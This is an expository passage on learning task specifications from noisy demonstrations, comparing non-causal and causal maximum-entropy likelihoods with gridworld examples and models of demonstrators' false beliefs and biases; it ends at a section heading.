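The formula describes a demonstrator that picks a successful trace with probability *p* and a failed trace otherwise. Within each group, it picks traces in the proportions in which a random walker would produce them. Nobody acts like this, but the model is a cautious choice. As long as the real demonstrator succeeds with probability *p*, the expected logarithm of *P*(*ξ* | *φ*)/*u*(*ξ*) is the same whether it prefers short routes, routes along the wall, or any others. A model with a built-in guess about routes would do better if the guess was right and worse if it was wrong. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues cite a worst-case guarantee of this kind for the causal version of the model.

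Assigning probabilities to whole traces also avoids a problem with models that work one action at a time, which can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two points, two of which share a first stretch before dividing, while the third is separate from the start. Ramachandran and Amir's formula gives the separate route 50% and the others 25% each, and the percentages change for the return trip. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. On the Pittsburgh taxi data, the maximum entropy model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model. The gain is small and comes from learning road costs rather than specifications.

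### The score

For *n* independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply. The factors *u*(*ξ*) are the same for every candidate, so they cancel when we compare two candidates. If *k* of the demonstrations satisfy *φ*, what remains of the log likelihood is

*k* ln(*p*/*q*) + (*n* − *k*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The observer doesn't know *p*, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate it by the demonstrated success rate, *k*/*n*. The expression then becomes

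score(*φ*) = *n* × [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))]

The part in brackets is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands on success with probability *p* and one with probability *q*. The score is in *nats*, the unit of natural log probability, so if two candidates have equal priors, the one that scores one nat higher is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

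Suppose an observer has ten demonstrations and two candidate tasks, A and B. Nine demonstrations satisfy A, which random actions satisfy 30% of the time. B is stricter, so every trace that satisfies B also satisfies A. Eight demonstrations satisfy B, which random actions satisfy only 5% of the time.

| Task | Successes | Failures | Chance success rate | Nats per success | Nats per failure | Score |
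|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.10 | −1.95 | 7.9 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.05 | 2.77 | −1.56 | 19.1 |

B leads by 11.1 nats, so with equal priors it is about 68,000 times as probable as A, even though the demonstrator failed at B more often than at A. If the task were A, the demonstrator would satisfy B only by accident. Under the model, this would happen in 0.9 × 0.05/0.3, or 15%, of attempts, and it would happen eight or more times in ten in only about one in 115,000 sets of demonstrations. If the task is B, satisfying A nine times is unsurprising, because every success at B is also a success at A.

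Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that, by Sanov's theorem, the score also measures how atypical the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator had acted at random. The probability that random actions would satisfy B at least eight times in ten is about 1.6 in a billion, and exp(−19.1) is about 5 in a billion. These are close on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters here.

The observer needs an accurate chance rate because the score depends on it so heavily. If B's true chance rate were 10% instead of 5%, its score would fall to 13.6, making B about 230 times less probable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that calculating the rate exactly is #P-complete, meaning that in general it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Estimating the rate by simulating random actions is easier, but if random actions complete a task only once in a million attempts,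 measuring that rate takes millions of simulated attempts. The rate also depends on how the environment is described. If the list of actions contains two versions of "left", the random walker drifts left, which may change every chance rate even though the demonstrator is the same.

### A task and its negation

The formula gives a task and its opposite the same score. Two of the ten demonstrations satisfy "not B", which random actions satisfy 95% of the time. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* and *q* with 1 − *q* just swaps the two terms in the brackets, so "not B" also scores 19.1. The score measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance, but not whether it is above or below chance, so satisfying "not B" 20% of the time scores the same as satisfying B 80% of the time.

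Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remove this symmetry by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. Any candidate with *p* below *q* gets a posterior of zero. That rules out "not B", since 0.2 is less than 0.95.

The assumption can exclude part of a true task. Random actions rarely break a prohibition that applies only when a goal is reached, because they rarely reach the goal. Suppose random actions lead to recharging wet in 5% of attempts, so that "never recharge while wet" has a chance success rate of 95%. A demonstrator that recharges in all ten attempts, but once while wet, has a demonstrated rate of only 90%, so the assumption rules out the prohibition as a candidate on its own. Combined with the goal of recharging, the prohibition does very well, scoring about 26 if random actions recharge dry in 4% of attempts. An observer who wants to learn a prohibition should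 therefore score it together with the goal it restricts, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did in their experiment.

A demonstrator can also do worse than chance at the whole task. If it always recharges wet because it believes that white tiles dry it, its demonstrated success rate is zero. The true task then gets a posterior of zero, whatever its prior.

### How skilled is the demonstrator?

The score uses a separate estimate of the demonstrator's success rate for each candidate, 90% for A and 80% for B. A full Bayesian treatment would put a prior on the success rate and average over it, so that a candidate's score wouldn't be inflated by using only the rate that best fits the demonstrations.

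For the ten demonstrations, this makes little difference. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable beforehand, the averages are 6.5 nats for A and 17.9 for B. Both candidates lose a similar amount, and B's lead becomes about 87,000 to 1. Fixing the success rate in advance matters more when the assumed rate is extreme. If the observer assumes the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time whatever its task is, B leads by about 43,000 to 1. If the assumed rate is 99.9%, B's two failures count heavily against it and its lead falls to about 390 to 1, which is still large.

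Fitting the success rate doesn't work with only one demonstration, because the rate can then only be 0 or 1. If the attempt failed, the true task has a rate of 0, which is below chance, so the model excludes it. Vazquez-Chanlatte therefore suggests fixing the rate in advance when there are few demonstrations and estimating it when there are many. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia fixed it at 0.9 when they scored a single failed demonstration. Whoever chooses this number is making an assumption about the demonstrator that the demonstration can't support.

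### The pull toward the smallest specification

B's lead over A was large. If only five of the ten demonstrations had satisfied B, it would still have scored 8.3, slightly more than A scored with nine. The model strongly favors strict tasks, and when two candidates fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one always scores higher.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove this as follows. Removing traces from a specification can't raise its chance success rate. If the removed traces aren't among the demonstrations, the demonstrated rate stays the same. The derivative of the bracketed part of the score with respect to *q* is

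(*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*))

which is negative whenever *q* is less than *p*. So lowering the chance rate always raises the score. In a series of nested specifications that the same demonstrations satisfy, the smallest has the highest score. Their search algorithm takes advantage of this to skip most of the larger ones.

The preference is sensible up to a point. Suppose someone draws the numbers 3, 81, 9 and 27 from an unknown set of whole numbers up to 100. The powers of three are a better guess than the odd numbers, because there are only five powers of three (counting 1) and 50 odd numbers, so random draws from the smaller set are 10⁴ times as likely to produce this sequence. Vazquez-Chanlatte shows that the likelihood reduces to this *size principle* when actions have deterministic outcomes, because the chance rate is then proportional to the number of traces in the specification. The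 same principle keeps the model from confusing a task with its side effects. A demonstrator that reaches yellow always leaves its starting tile, but random walkers nearly always leave it too, so "leave the starting tile" scores badly.

Taken to its limit, though, the preference is absurd. One possible specification is "exactly these ten traces", where each trace is a different sequence of ten steps with four possible moves at each step. Random actions produce any given trace with a probability of at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million, so they satisfy the specification at a chance rate of at most about one in 100,000. The demonstrated success rate is 100% because the specification includes the demonstrator's mistakes. The score is therefore at least 115 nats, far above B's 19.1. Yet this candidate would not help anyone predict the eleventh demonstration, and a single new route would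 refute it if the fitted success rate of 100% were kept.

The likelihood does not prevent this, as Vazquez-Chanlatte acknowledges. Leaving such specifications out of the candidate class prevents it, as does giving them a low prior because they take so long to write down. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues made a related objection, that the method's performance relies heavily on how someone builds the pool of candidates by hand. The mathematics supports this objection, so a good result from this score partly reflects the choice of pool.

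A short list of candidates doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the model also treats habits as requirements. Suppose there are three yellow tiles that random actions reach equally often, and the demonstrator recharges at the same one all ten times. "Recharge at that tile" has a third of the chance rate of "recharge", so the score favours it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. That tile may be special, but the demonstrator may also have just gone the way it knew. In that case its ten choices were one choice repeated, yet the model counts them as ten independent coincidences. More demonstrations from the same demonstrator would only increase the model's confidence that the tile matters, whereas moving the starting tile would help to separate the two explanations.

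### Near misses and wild failures

Every failed trace contributes the same factor, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), however the demonstrator failed. A failure multiplies the likelihood of task B relative to random actions by 0.21, whether the demonstrator dried off and walked straight toward the yellow tile but ran out of time one step short, or wandered around the opposite corner. Two candidates with the same success counts and chance rates therefore get the same score, even if every failure was a near miss for one and unrelated to the other.

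The treatment of unfinished demonstrations shows how artificial this is. We can extend the formula to them by adding up the probabilities of all the ways in which the trace could continue. Let *r* be the probability that random actions would complete the task from the current position. The likelihood relative to random actions is then

*r* × *p*/*q* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)

Suppose the demonstrator is next to a yellow tile with one step left, and one of the four moves would complete task B. With *r* at about 0.25, the unfinished trace is about 4.2 times as probable under B as under random actions. If the demonstrator then uses its last step to move toward the yellow tile but the wind blows it aside, the ratio drops to 0.21, and the trace becomes evidence against B. An observer who saw the intended move would have taken it as evidence for B.

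This is a serious limitation, because a failed attempt like the one in the opening example gives information about the task through the demonstrator's intended moves. To use them, a model has to assign a probability to each move, given what the demonstrator knew when making it.

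## Slips of the environment: a demonstrator who corrects course

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' likelihood assigns probabilities to whole traces, which record the wind's effects along with the demonstrator's moves. Multiplying the probability of every successful trace by *p*/*q* therefore raises the probability of lucky gusts as well as good decisions. This is harmless when every action has a certain outcome. With a slip probability of 1/32, though, about 27% of ten-step attempts contain at least one slip, and the demonstrator's moves after a slip are some of the best evidence about its task.

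### Luck that comes later

Suppose a demonstrator has one choice to make. A safe action completes the task with probability 0.9, and a risky one with probability 0.5. Let the rationality coefficient be 5. The earlier model multiplies the chance probability of each successful trace by e⁵, or about 148.4, and leaves failed traces as they are. The two actions then have these weights:

safe: 0.9 × 148.4 + 0.1 = 133.7

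risky: 0.5 × 148.4 + 0.5 = 74.7

So the modelled demonstrator picks the safe action with probability 133.7/208.4, or about 64%. A larger coefficient hardly changes this, because the failed traces stop mattering and the weights approach a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5. Even a perfectly rational demonstrator would take the risky action more than a third of the time.

This happens because the model changes the odds of the gamble. In its traces, the risky action succeeds 99.3% of the time instead of 50%. Fitting the coefficient to a realistic success rate doesn't help. If the demonstrator succeeds 85% of the time, it must choose the safe action 87.5% of the time, because no other frequency produces that success rate in this environment. The fitted model puts the safe action at 57% and reaches 85% success by raising the odds of success above their true values.

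A model of this kind is *non-causal*, because the probability of an action depends on chance events that come after it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to conditioning the dynamics on success, which gives the modelled agent unrealistic control over its environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the agent as accepting a penalty in exchange for luck. In their example, a long path always reaches a goal with a reward of 1, while a shortcut has a half chance of reaching the goal and a half chance of a reward of −100. The non-causal model subtracts only ln 2, or about 0.69, from the goal's reward when it values the shortcut, however bad the other outcome is. With enough discounting, it predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, which loses 49.5 on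 average before discounting. *DERAIL* (2020) includes this layout in a set of diagnostic tasks, to catch learning algorithms that mishandle uncertain outcomes.

A causal model weights each action by its expected result at the moment of choice. The safe action is worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and the risky one 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Their weights are therefore e⁴·⁵ ≈ 90 and e²·⁵ ≈ 12.2, and the demonstrator picks the safe action about 88% of the time. If a demonstrator makes ten such choices and takes the safe action every time, the choices alone are about 290 times as probable under the causal model of this task as under random actions. Under the non-causal model they are only 12 times as probable as under random actions, so using that model loses most of the evidence in the demonstrator's caution.

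### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed the causal model for inverse reinforcement learning, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia adapted it to specifications. It describes the demonstrator by a *policy* *π*, which gives the probability of each action after each history. The *causal entropy* of a policy over *T* steps is

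H = Σₜ E[−ln *π*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)]

where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t* and *h*ₜ is everything that has happened up to that choice. Ordinary conditional entropy would use the complete sequence of states instead, including gusts still to come. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares the two to describing a race. A live commentator has to report positions as they change, while someone who already knows how the race went can get by with a shorter description.

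The rule is to choose the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that succeed at the required rate. This is closer to the previous section's derivation than it looks. That derivation minimised the KL divergence from random actions over all distributions on traces, including ones in which the wind blows less often than it really does. If we allow only distributions that some policy can produce, the wind's probabilities are the same in *P* and *u* and cancel, which leaves

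KL(*P* ‖ *u*) = *T* ln|*A*| − H

Maximising causal entropy still keeps the demonstrator's actions as close to random as the success rate permits, but the demonstrator can no longer improve its results by controlling random events in the environment.

### Working backwards from the end

The solution is a recursion called the *soft Bellman backup*. It starts at the complete traces, where the value is the rationality coefficient for a success and 0 for a failure:

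*V*(*h*) = *λφ*(*h*) if the history *h* is complete

It then moves back one step at a time. At a chance event, it averages over the possible next states:

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*h* followed by *a* and *s*′)

At a choice, it combines the actions by *log-sum-exp*:

*V*(*h*) = ln Σₐ exp(*Q*(*h*, *a*))

The probability of an action is then

*π*(*a* | *h*) = exp(*Q*(*h*, *a*) − *V*(*h*))

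Log-sum-exp is close to the maximum when one action is much better than the rest, and replacing it with the maximum gives the standard method for finding an optimal policy. (The prose in Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's paper assigns the average and the log-sum-exp to the wrong kinds of node, but their equations match the description here.) The non-causal model in effect uses a form of log-sum-exp at chance events as well, so it values the risky action at 4.3 instead of 2.5.

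This recursion can use the intended moves, which the earlier score ignored. At the end of the previous section, a demonstrator with one step left moved toward a yellow tile and the wind blew it aside. Under the non-causal model, that step cut the likelihood of the task relative to random actions from 4.2 to 0.21. Under the causal model with a coefficient of 5, the move toward yellow has a value of 5 × 31/32 ≈ 4.84 and the other three moves 0, so the demonstrator picks it 98% of the time, compared with 25% for a random walker. The step therefore multiplies the relative likelihood by 3.9 wherever the wind pushes the demonstrator, because the probability of the gust cancels.

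Unfinished demonstrations need no special treatment either. The observer multiplies only the probabilities of the choices made so far, because the recursion already accounts for every possible continuation.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss among predictors that see only the past. For specifications, we can see why by adding up ln *π* along a trace. Each step contributes *Q* − *V*, and *Q* is the expected value of the next *V*, so on average everything cancels except the first and last *V*. The expected log probability of the demonstrator's choices is therefore *λp* − *V*(start), where *p* is the demonstrator's success rate. As with the non-causal model, this value doesn't depend on which routes the demonstrator prefers, as long as the success rate and the dynamics are right.

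The same three researchers tested the principle on rewards, using five noisy 100-step demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering. A controller built from the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations. A competing method, which looked for costs that made the demonstrations optimal, did poorly because no such costs existed.

Accounting for risk also weakens the preference for the smallest specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that a good candidate must now make the demonstrator's actions look like the only good ones without making them look reckless. Removing traces from a specification helps with the first but can hurt the second. Suppose the demonstrator takes a route beside the water. It works 90% of the time under a broader candidate that counts slipping in and drying off as success, but only 60% of the time under a stricter candidate that doesn't. Another route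 works 80% of the time under both. Under the broader candidate, the demonstrator took the better route, so the choice has a probability of at least one half whatever the coefficient. Under the stricter candidate, it took the worse route, so the probability is at most one half. The stricter candidate can therefore score lower even if the demonstrator never slipped, which could not happen under the non-causal score.

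### Fitting the rationality coefficient

The non-causal model had a formula for the coefficient, but the causal model needs a search. The search is easy because the policy's success rate always rises with the coefficient. When the coefficient is zero, the demonstrator acts at random, and as the coefficient grows, the success rate approaches the best the environment allows.

The method is *bisection*. In the safe-or-risky example, suppose the target success rate is 85%. Doubling the coefficient from 1 gives a range between 4, which produces a success rate of 83.3%, and 8, which produces 88.4%. The midpoint, 6, gives 86.7%, which is too high, so the answer lies between 4 and 6. Next, 5 gives 85.2%, which is slightly too high, and 4.5 gives 84.3%, which is too low. The search settles at about 4.86. Each trial runs the whole recursion again, but ten halvings shrink a range of 4 to less than 0.004.

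The target success rate has to be achievable. Nobody can succeed more than 90% of the time in this example, so if a demonstrator happens to succeed in every attempt, no finite coefficient will match its record. Perfect records will be common when there are only one or two demonstrations. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore fixed the coefficient at 10. They got nearly identical results when they instead brought the success rate as close to 80% as possible.

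### Merging equivalent histories

The recursion, if run directly, visits every history for each candidate and each trial coefficient. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid this by compressing the tree of histories into a *binary decision diagram*, a standard data structure for functions with yes-or-no answers.

The uncompressed tree alternates between the demonstrator's choices and chance events, and each leaf is marked 1 for success or 0 for failure. Two operations shrink the tree. The first merges identical subtrees. For example, two demonstrators who reach the same tile at the same time, both dry and neither yet recharged, face the same possible futures however they got there, so the tree needs only one copy of those futures. The second operation deletes any choice or chance event that doesn't affect the outcome. Once a demonstrator has touched lava, for instance, every continuation fails,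 so the subtree shrinks to a single 0.

The recursion must correct for the deleted choices. The log-sum-exp of four equal values is that value plus ln 4, so *n* deleted choices with four actions each add *n* ln 4. Deleted chance events add nothing, because averaging equal values leaves the value unchanged. Vazquez-Chanlatte found that omitting this correction made no qualitative difference in later experiments.

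The diagram grows at most linearly with the length of the episode. At any moment, success depends only on the demonstrator's tile, the candidate's memory state and whatever part of the current move and gust has already been settled. The number of such combinations is fixed, so each extra step can add only a limited number of nodes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's bound is

size ≤ *T* × (log₂|*A*| + *c*) × 2ᶜ × |*A*| × |*S*| × *m*

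where |*S*| is the number of environment states, *m* is the number of memory states and *c* is the number of coin flips needed to simulate one gust of wind. For the running example, with 64 tiles, five memory states and five coins, the bound is about 2.9 million nodes. Doubling the episode to twenty steps doubles the bound, whereas it multiplies the number of histories by about a billion.

The observer can know *m* without knowing the true task, because it scores one candidate task at a time and each candidate comes with its own memory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge that pairing the environment's states with the candidate's memory states and the time would be a simpler way to get linear growth. The diagram, however, finds further redundancies automatically.

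The method requires finitely many states and actions, and the observer must know the transition probabilities, which fair coin flips must be able to reproduce at least approximately. A slip probability of 1/32, for example, is the chance of five heads in a row. A probability of 1/10 can only be approximated, and the nearest value is 3/32 with five flips or 102/1,024 with ten. Each additional flip roughly doubles the bound.

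The task's memory must also be small. "Never step on the same tile twice" is a short rule, but an automaton for it must record which tiles the demonstrator has visited, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the length of the walk. In the worst case, the automaton is as large as the tree of histories and the bound doesn't help. Vazquez-Chanlatte adds that a random yes-or-no function usually has an intractably large diagram, and that building a diagram can take exponential time even from a short formula.

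### Six demonstrations, then a single failure

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on an 8 × 8 gridworld in which the demonstrator slips to the left with probability 1/32. The true task was the one from the running example, with a limit of ten steps. Of the six unlabelled demonstrations, only the one mentioned earlier failed, because the slips left the demonstrator no time to dry off. The demonstrations that stayed out of the water were also suboptimal, given the risk of slipping.

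The scores for their eight candidates are log likelihoods relative to a demonstrator that acts at random.

| Candidate | Relative log likelihood (nats) | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Anything counts as success | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |
| Recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 | 850 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 | 523 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 |
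| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 | 1,842 |
| All three rules (the true task) | 27 | 577 |

The true task ranked first despite the failed demonstration. It led the runner-up by 12 nats, so only a prior that favoured leaving out the lava rule by more than 160,000 to 1 would reverse the order.

The two prohibitions scored poorly without a goal. A demonstrator that only wanted to avoid lava would have no reason to walk past it on the way to a yellow tile. The effect of the lava rule depends heavily on the other rules. Adding it to "recharge" lowers the score by 1 nat, but adding it to "recharge, but not while wet" raises the score by 12, so an observer who tested the rules one at a time could easily have rejected it.

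The compressed diagram for the true task has 577 nodes, whereas listing every combination of time, tile, action and memory state with the five-state automaton would take 12,800 entries. No diagram took more than two seconds to build.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. All the candidates were combinations of the true task's three parts, so the method never had to reject a plausible rule from outside the task, such as a requirement to visit brown before blue. The experiment also doesn't show what the causal model adds, because there are no scores from the non-causal model for the same six demonstrations. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded, so the non-causal model might have done well too.

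Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared the two models on the failed attempt that opens their paper, in which the wind blows the demonstrator off course. They used 15 steps, a slip probability of 1/32 and an assumed success rate of 0.9. The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as each of "avoid lava", "recharge" and random behaviour. With equal priors on these four, the true task would have a posterior probability of at least 50% after one failed demonstration.

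The non-causal model gave relative log likelihoods of −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true task. It therefore ranked the true task last, and all three below random behaviour. The margin between the last two is only about 1%, but the order is no accident. Scores this low mean that the trace violated all three candidates, and a violation multiplies the likelihood by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). With *p* fixed at 0.9, this factor is smallest for the candidate with the lowest chance success rate, which is the strictest one. Whenever a single trace violates every candidate, the non-causal model will rank the strictest last, whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. (The published figures are probably in bits, since in nats this factor can't go below ln 0.1, or −2.3.)

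The comparison convincingly shows the non-causal model's flaw, because the flaw follows from the formula. It is weaker evidence for the causal model, whose threefold advantage comes from one trace in one small world. A prior that favoured "recharge" by three to one for its simplicity would nearly cancel that advantage.

### Larger worlds

Later work has made better use of this likelihood but has not made it much faster to compute. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* treats the calculation as a black box inside a search over automata and needs only one or two demonstrations, which may be incomplete. Its experiments still used an 8 × 8 grid and 15 steps. The two searches took about nine and six minutes, most of it spent computing a policy for each new automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues name faster planners, and planners that don't need a model of the dynamics, as the first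 priority for further research. Slides from FMCAD, a conference on formal methods, present a way to learn a task as several small automata inside the same search, with an overhead comparable to that of learning one large automaton. The result is easier to read, but planning takes as much computation as before.

IRL has scaled much further, but partly by ignoring slips. Gleave and Toyer cover two methods, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, that work on simulated robots with continuous movements and don't need a model of the dynamics. Guided cost learning is well-founded only when each action has only one possible outcome, and many of the key results for adversarial IRL also depend on this assumption. Neither is a ready-made replacement for the causal likelihood in a windy world.

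Other researchers have changed the problem. *LATMOS* (2025) learns an automaton-like model of a task from sequences of observations, so nobody has to define labels such as "lava" and "water" by hand. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) infers formulas that can include probabilities, such as reaching a goal at least 90% of the time, which a specification over single traces can't express. But each example it learns from is a complete probabilistic model of a strategy acting in its environment, labelled as good or bad. That is far more information than an observer gets from six unlabelled walks.

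Even in a small world, the causal model depends on knowing about the wind. Suppose a demonstrator can reach yellow by a short route with four steps beside the lava or by a longer, safe route. The wind blows toward the lava with probability 1/32 at each step, so the short route fails about 12% of the time. With a coefficient of 20, a demonstrator that only has to avoid lava takes the long route 92% of the time. If it does so in each of ten demonstrations, an observer who knows about the wind favours the false rule "never step next to lava" by only 2.4 to 1, which a mild preference for simpler tasks would correct. An observer who thinks there is no wind considers the two routes equally good and favours the false rule by 1,024 to 1.

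Vazquez-Chanlatte hopes that the worst-case guarantee will cover small discrepancies between the observer's model and the demonstrator's, but the guarantee assumes that the dynamics are right. The same thesis makes a more practical suggestion for when the observer's map may be slightly wrong, which is to deliberately add some slipping to the model. The modelled demonstrator then keeps its distance from obstacles, as a careful person would, but still uses a narrow corridor when there is no other way through.

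## Patterned mistakes: short planning, bias and false belief

Both likelihoods so far treat the demonstrator's errors as independent across attempts. If the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, an observer using such a likelihood will conclude that the demonstrator wanted the result. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that treats these choices as optimal apart from random noise may predict them well and still be wrong about what the person values.

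### Ten detours

Suppose a short corridor leads to a yellow recharging tile, and a longer route to the same tile passes a brown one. The demonstrator only wants to recharge, but it wrongly believes that a locked door blocks the corridor, so it takes the longer route in all ten demonstrations. The observer knows that the corridor is open and considers two tasks: "recharge", with a prior of 95%, and "visit brown, then recharge", with a prior of 5%.

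Let the corridor lead to a successful recharge 95% of the time and the detour 80% of the time, with a rationality coefficient of 20. Under the causal model, a demonstrator with the plain task takes the detour with probability

1/(1 + exp(20 × (0.95 − 0.80))) = 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 4.7%

A demonstrator with the brown rule can't succeed by going through the corridor, so it takes the detour almost every time. After ten detours, the brown rule is about 900 billion times as probable as the plain task.

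Lowering the rationality coefficient doesn't make the true task the more probable one. Even a demonstrator that chose its route by tossing a coin would take the detour ten times running with probability only 1 in 1,024, and the brown rule would still lead by 54 to 1. Random errors can raise the probability of taking the worse of two routes to at most one half, so they can't explain a demonstrator that consistently prefers the worse route.

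Now suppose the observer allows for the false belief and gives it a prior of 10%, whatever the task. There are four combinations:

| Task | Demonstrator's belief | Prior | Probability of ten detours | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | Corridor open | 0.855 | Under 1 in 10 trillion | About 0 |
| Recharge | Corridor locked | 0.095 | About 1 | 0.095 |
| Brown, then recharge | Corridor open | 0.045 | About 1 | 0.045 |
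| Brown, then recharge | Corridor locked | 0.005 | About 1 | 0.005 |

The plain task now has a posterior of 0.095/0.145, or 66%. Another hundred detours would leave it at about 66%, because every remaining explanation predicts each detour with near certainty. The observer needs evidence about what the demonstrator believes. If the demonstrator passes a spot where it can see that the corridor is open, and then walks through the corridor, the brown rule is almost ruled out.

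Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested an inference of this kind. An agent leaves an open Chinese restaurant for a room from which it can see a Japanese one, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. An observer can infer that the agent likes Japanese food best, but only by taking into account that the agent didn't know the restaurant was closed. Their method uses the language model GPT-4o to estimate how probable each action is under each of 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, and then applies Bayes' rule. It gave the ranking Japanese, Chinese, Mexican a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when they asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, the method's probability for the same ranking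 fell to 0.3%.

The observer may also be the one who is wrong, for example if the corridor really is locked and the observer's map is out of date. Economists who infer preferences from choices often start from a similar idea. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people choose optimally, and their choices look random only because they can see something that the observer can't. But the standard version draws new hidden influences at every step, so it can't explain ten identical detours any better than random error can.

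### Inferring the task and the mistake together

The general remedy is to put the causes of mistakes among the unknowns. Write *b* for what the demonstrator believes about the environment at the start, *z* for its biases and *d* for its planning depth, the number of steps it looks ahead. The joint posterior is

P(*φ*, *b*, *z*, *d* | *X*, *M*) ∝ P(*φ*) × P(*b*, *z*, *d*) × Πₜ P(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *φ*, *b*, *z*, *d*)

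The first factor is still the prior over tasks. The second is the prior over causes of mistakes, which includes the 10% probability of the false belief about the corridor. The product runs over every choice in the demonstrations. To calculate each term, the observer has to plan as the demonstrator would, using the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, distorting the values as its biases would, and stopping the search after *d* steps. The true transition probabilities cancel, as before, but the true dynamics still determine what the demonstrator sees, and so how its beliefs change.

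Summing over the causes gives the posterior for the task alone:

P(*φ* | *X*, *M*) = Σ P(*φ*, *b*, *z*, *d* | *X*, *M*)

The sum runs over all values of *b*, *z* and *d*. In the corridor example, this step adds 0.045 and 0.005 for the brown rule.

Multiplying P(*φ*) by P(*b*, *z*, *d*) assumes that the task is independent of the beliefs and biases. Evans and colleagues also assume that the beliefs and biases are independent of each other, and give each component a uniform prior over a limited range. Independence keeps the calculation simple but can be unrealistic, since someone who badly wants to eat at a restaurant has probably checked whether it is open.

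### Temptation and ignorance

Evans and colleagues model agents with two systematic faults. The agents can hold false beliefs, which they update by Bayes' rule as they look around, and they can be inconsistent over time. The inconsistency comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *k* × delay. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), and changes its mind when the thirtieth day arrives. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, whereas a *sophisticated* agent does and plans around it.

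In their main example, an agent sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same donut shop was closer to the agent's starting point, so the route makes no sense for an agent that only wanted donuts or only wanted the cafe. Some invented numbers show how a naive agent could take it. Let donuts be worth 10 and the cafe 18, with *k* = 1. The near donut shop is three steps from the start, the far one four and the cafe six. At the start their values are 10/4 = 2.5, 10/5 = 2 and 18/7 ≈ 2.6, so the agent heads for the cafe. Three steps later, the far donut shop is one step away and the cafe three, so their values are 10/2 = 5 and 18/4 = 4.5, and the agent goes in for donuts. Ordinary exponential discounting can't produce this switch, because each step towards both places multiplies their values by the same factor. A sophisticated agent would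 take a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

Evans and colleagues infer the agent's utilities (rewards), beliefs, type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting), discount rate and noise level. They put the continuous quantities on a grid and compute the posterior exactly. In one test, the agent ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. Their model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. With a model that lacked time inconsistency, they inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise.

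They then compared the model with people. One group of 120 participants knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the cafe before. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive route and 40 for the sophisticated one. For the long route around the donut shop, one wrote that the agent had been heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. The three most likely explanations for each route were the same for the model and for these participants, and false beliefs and simple preferences rated above time inconsistency in both cases.

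The evidence from the repeated choices is weaker. Of 50 participants, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It also isn't directly comparable to the model's 59%, which is a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. The experiment does show that many people don't assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

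### Plans that stop too soon

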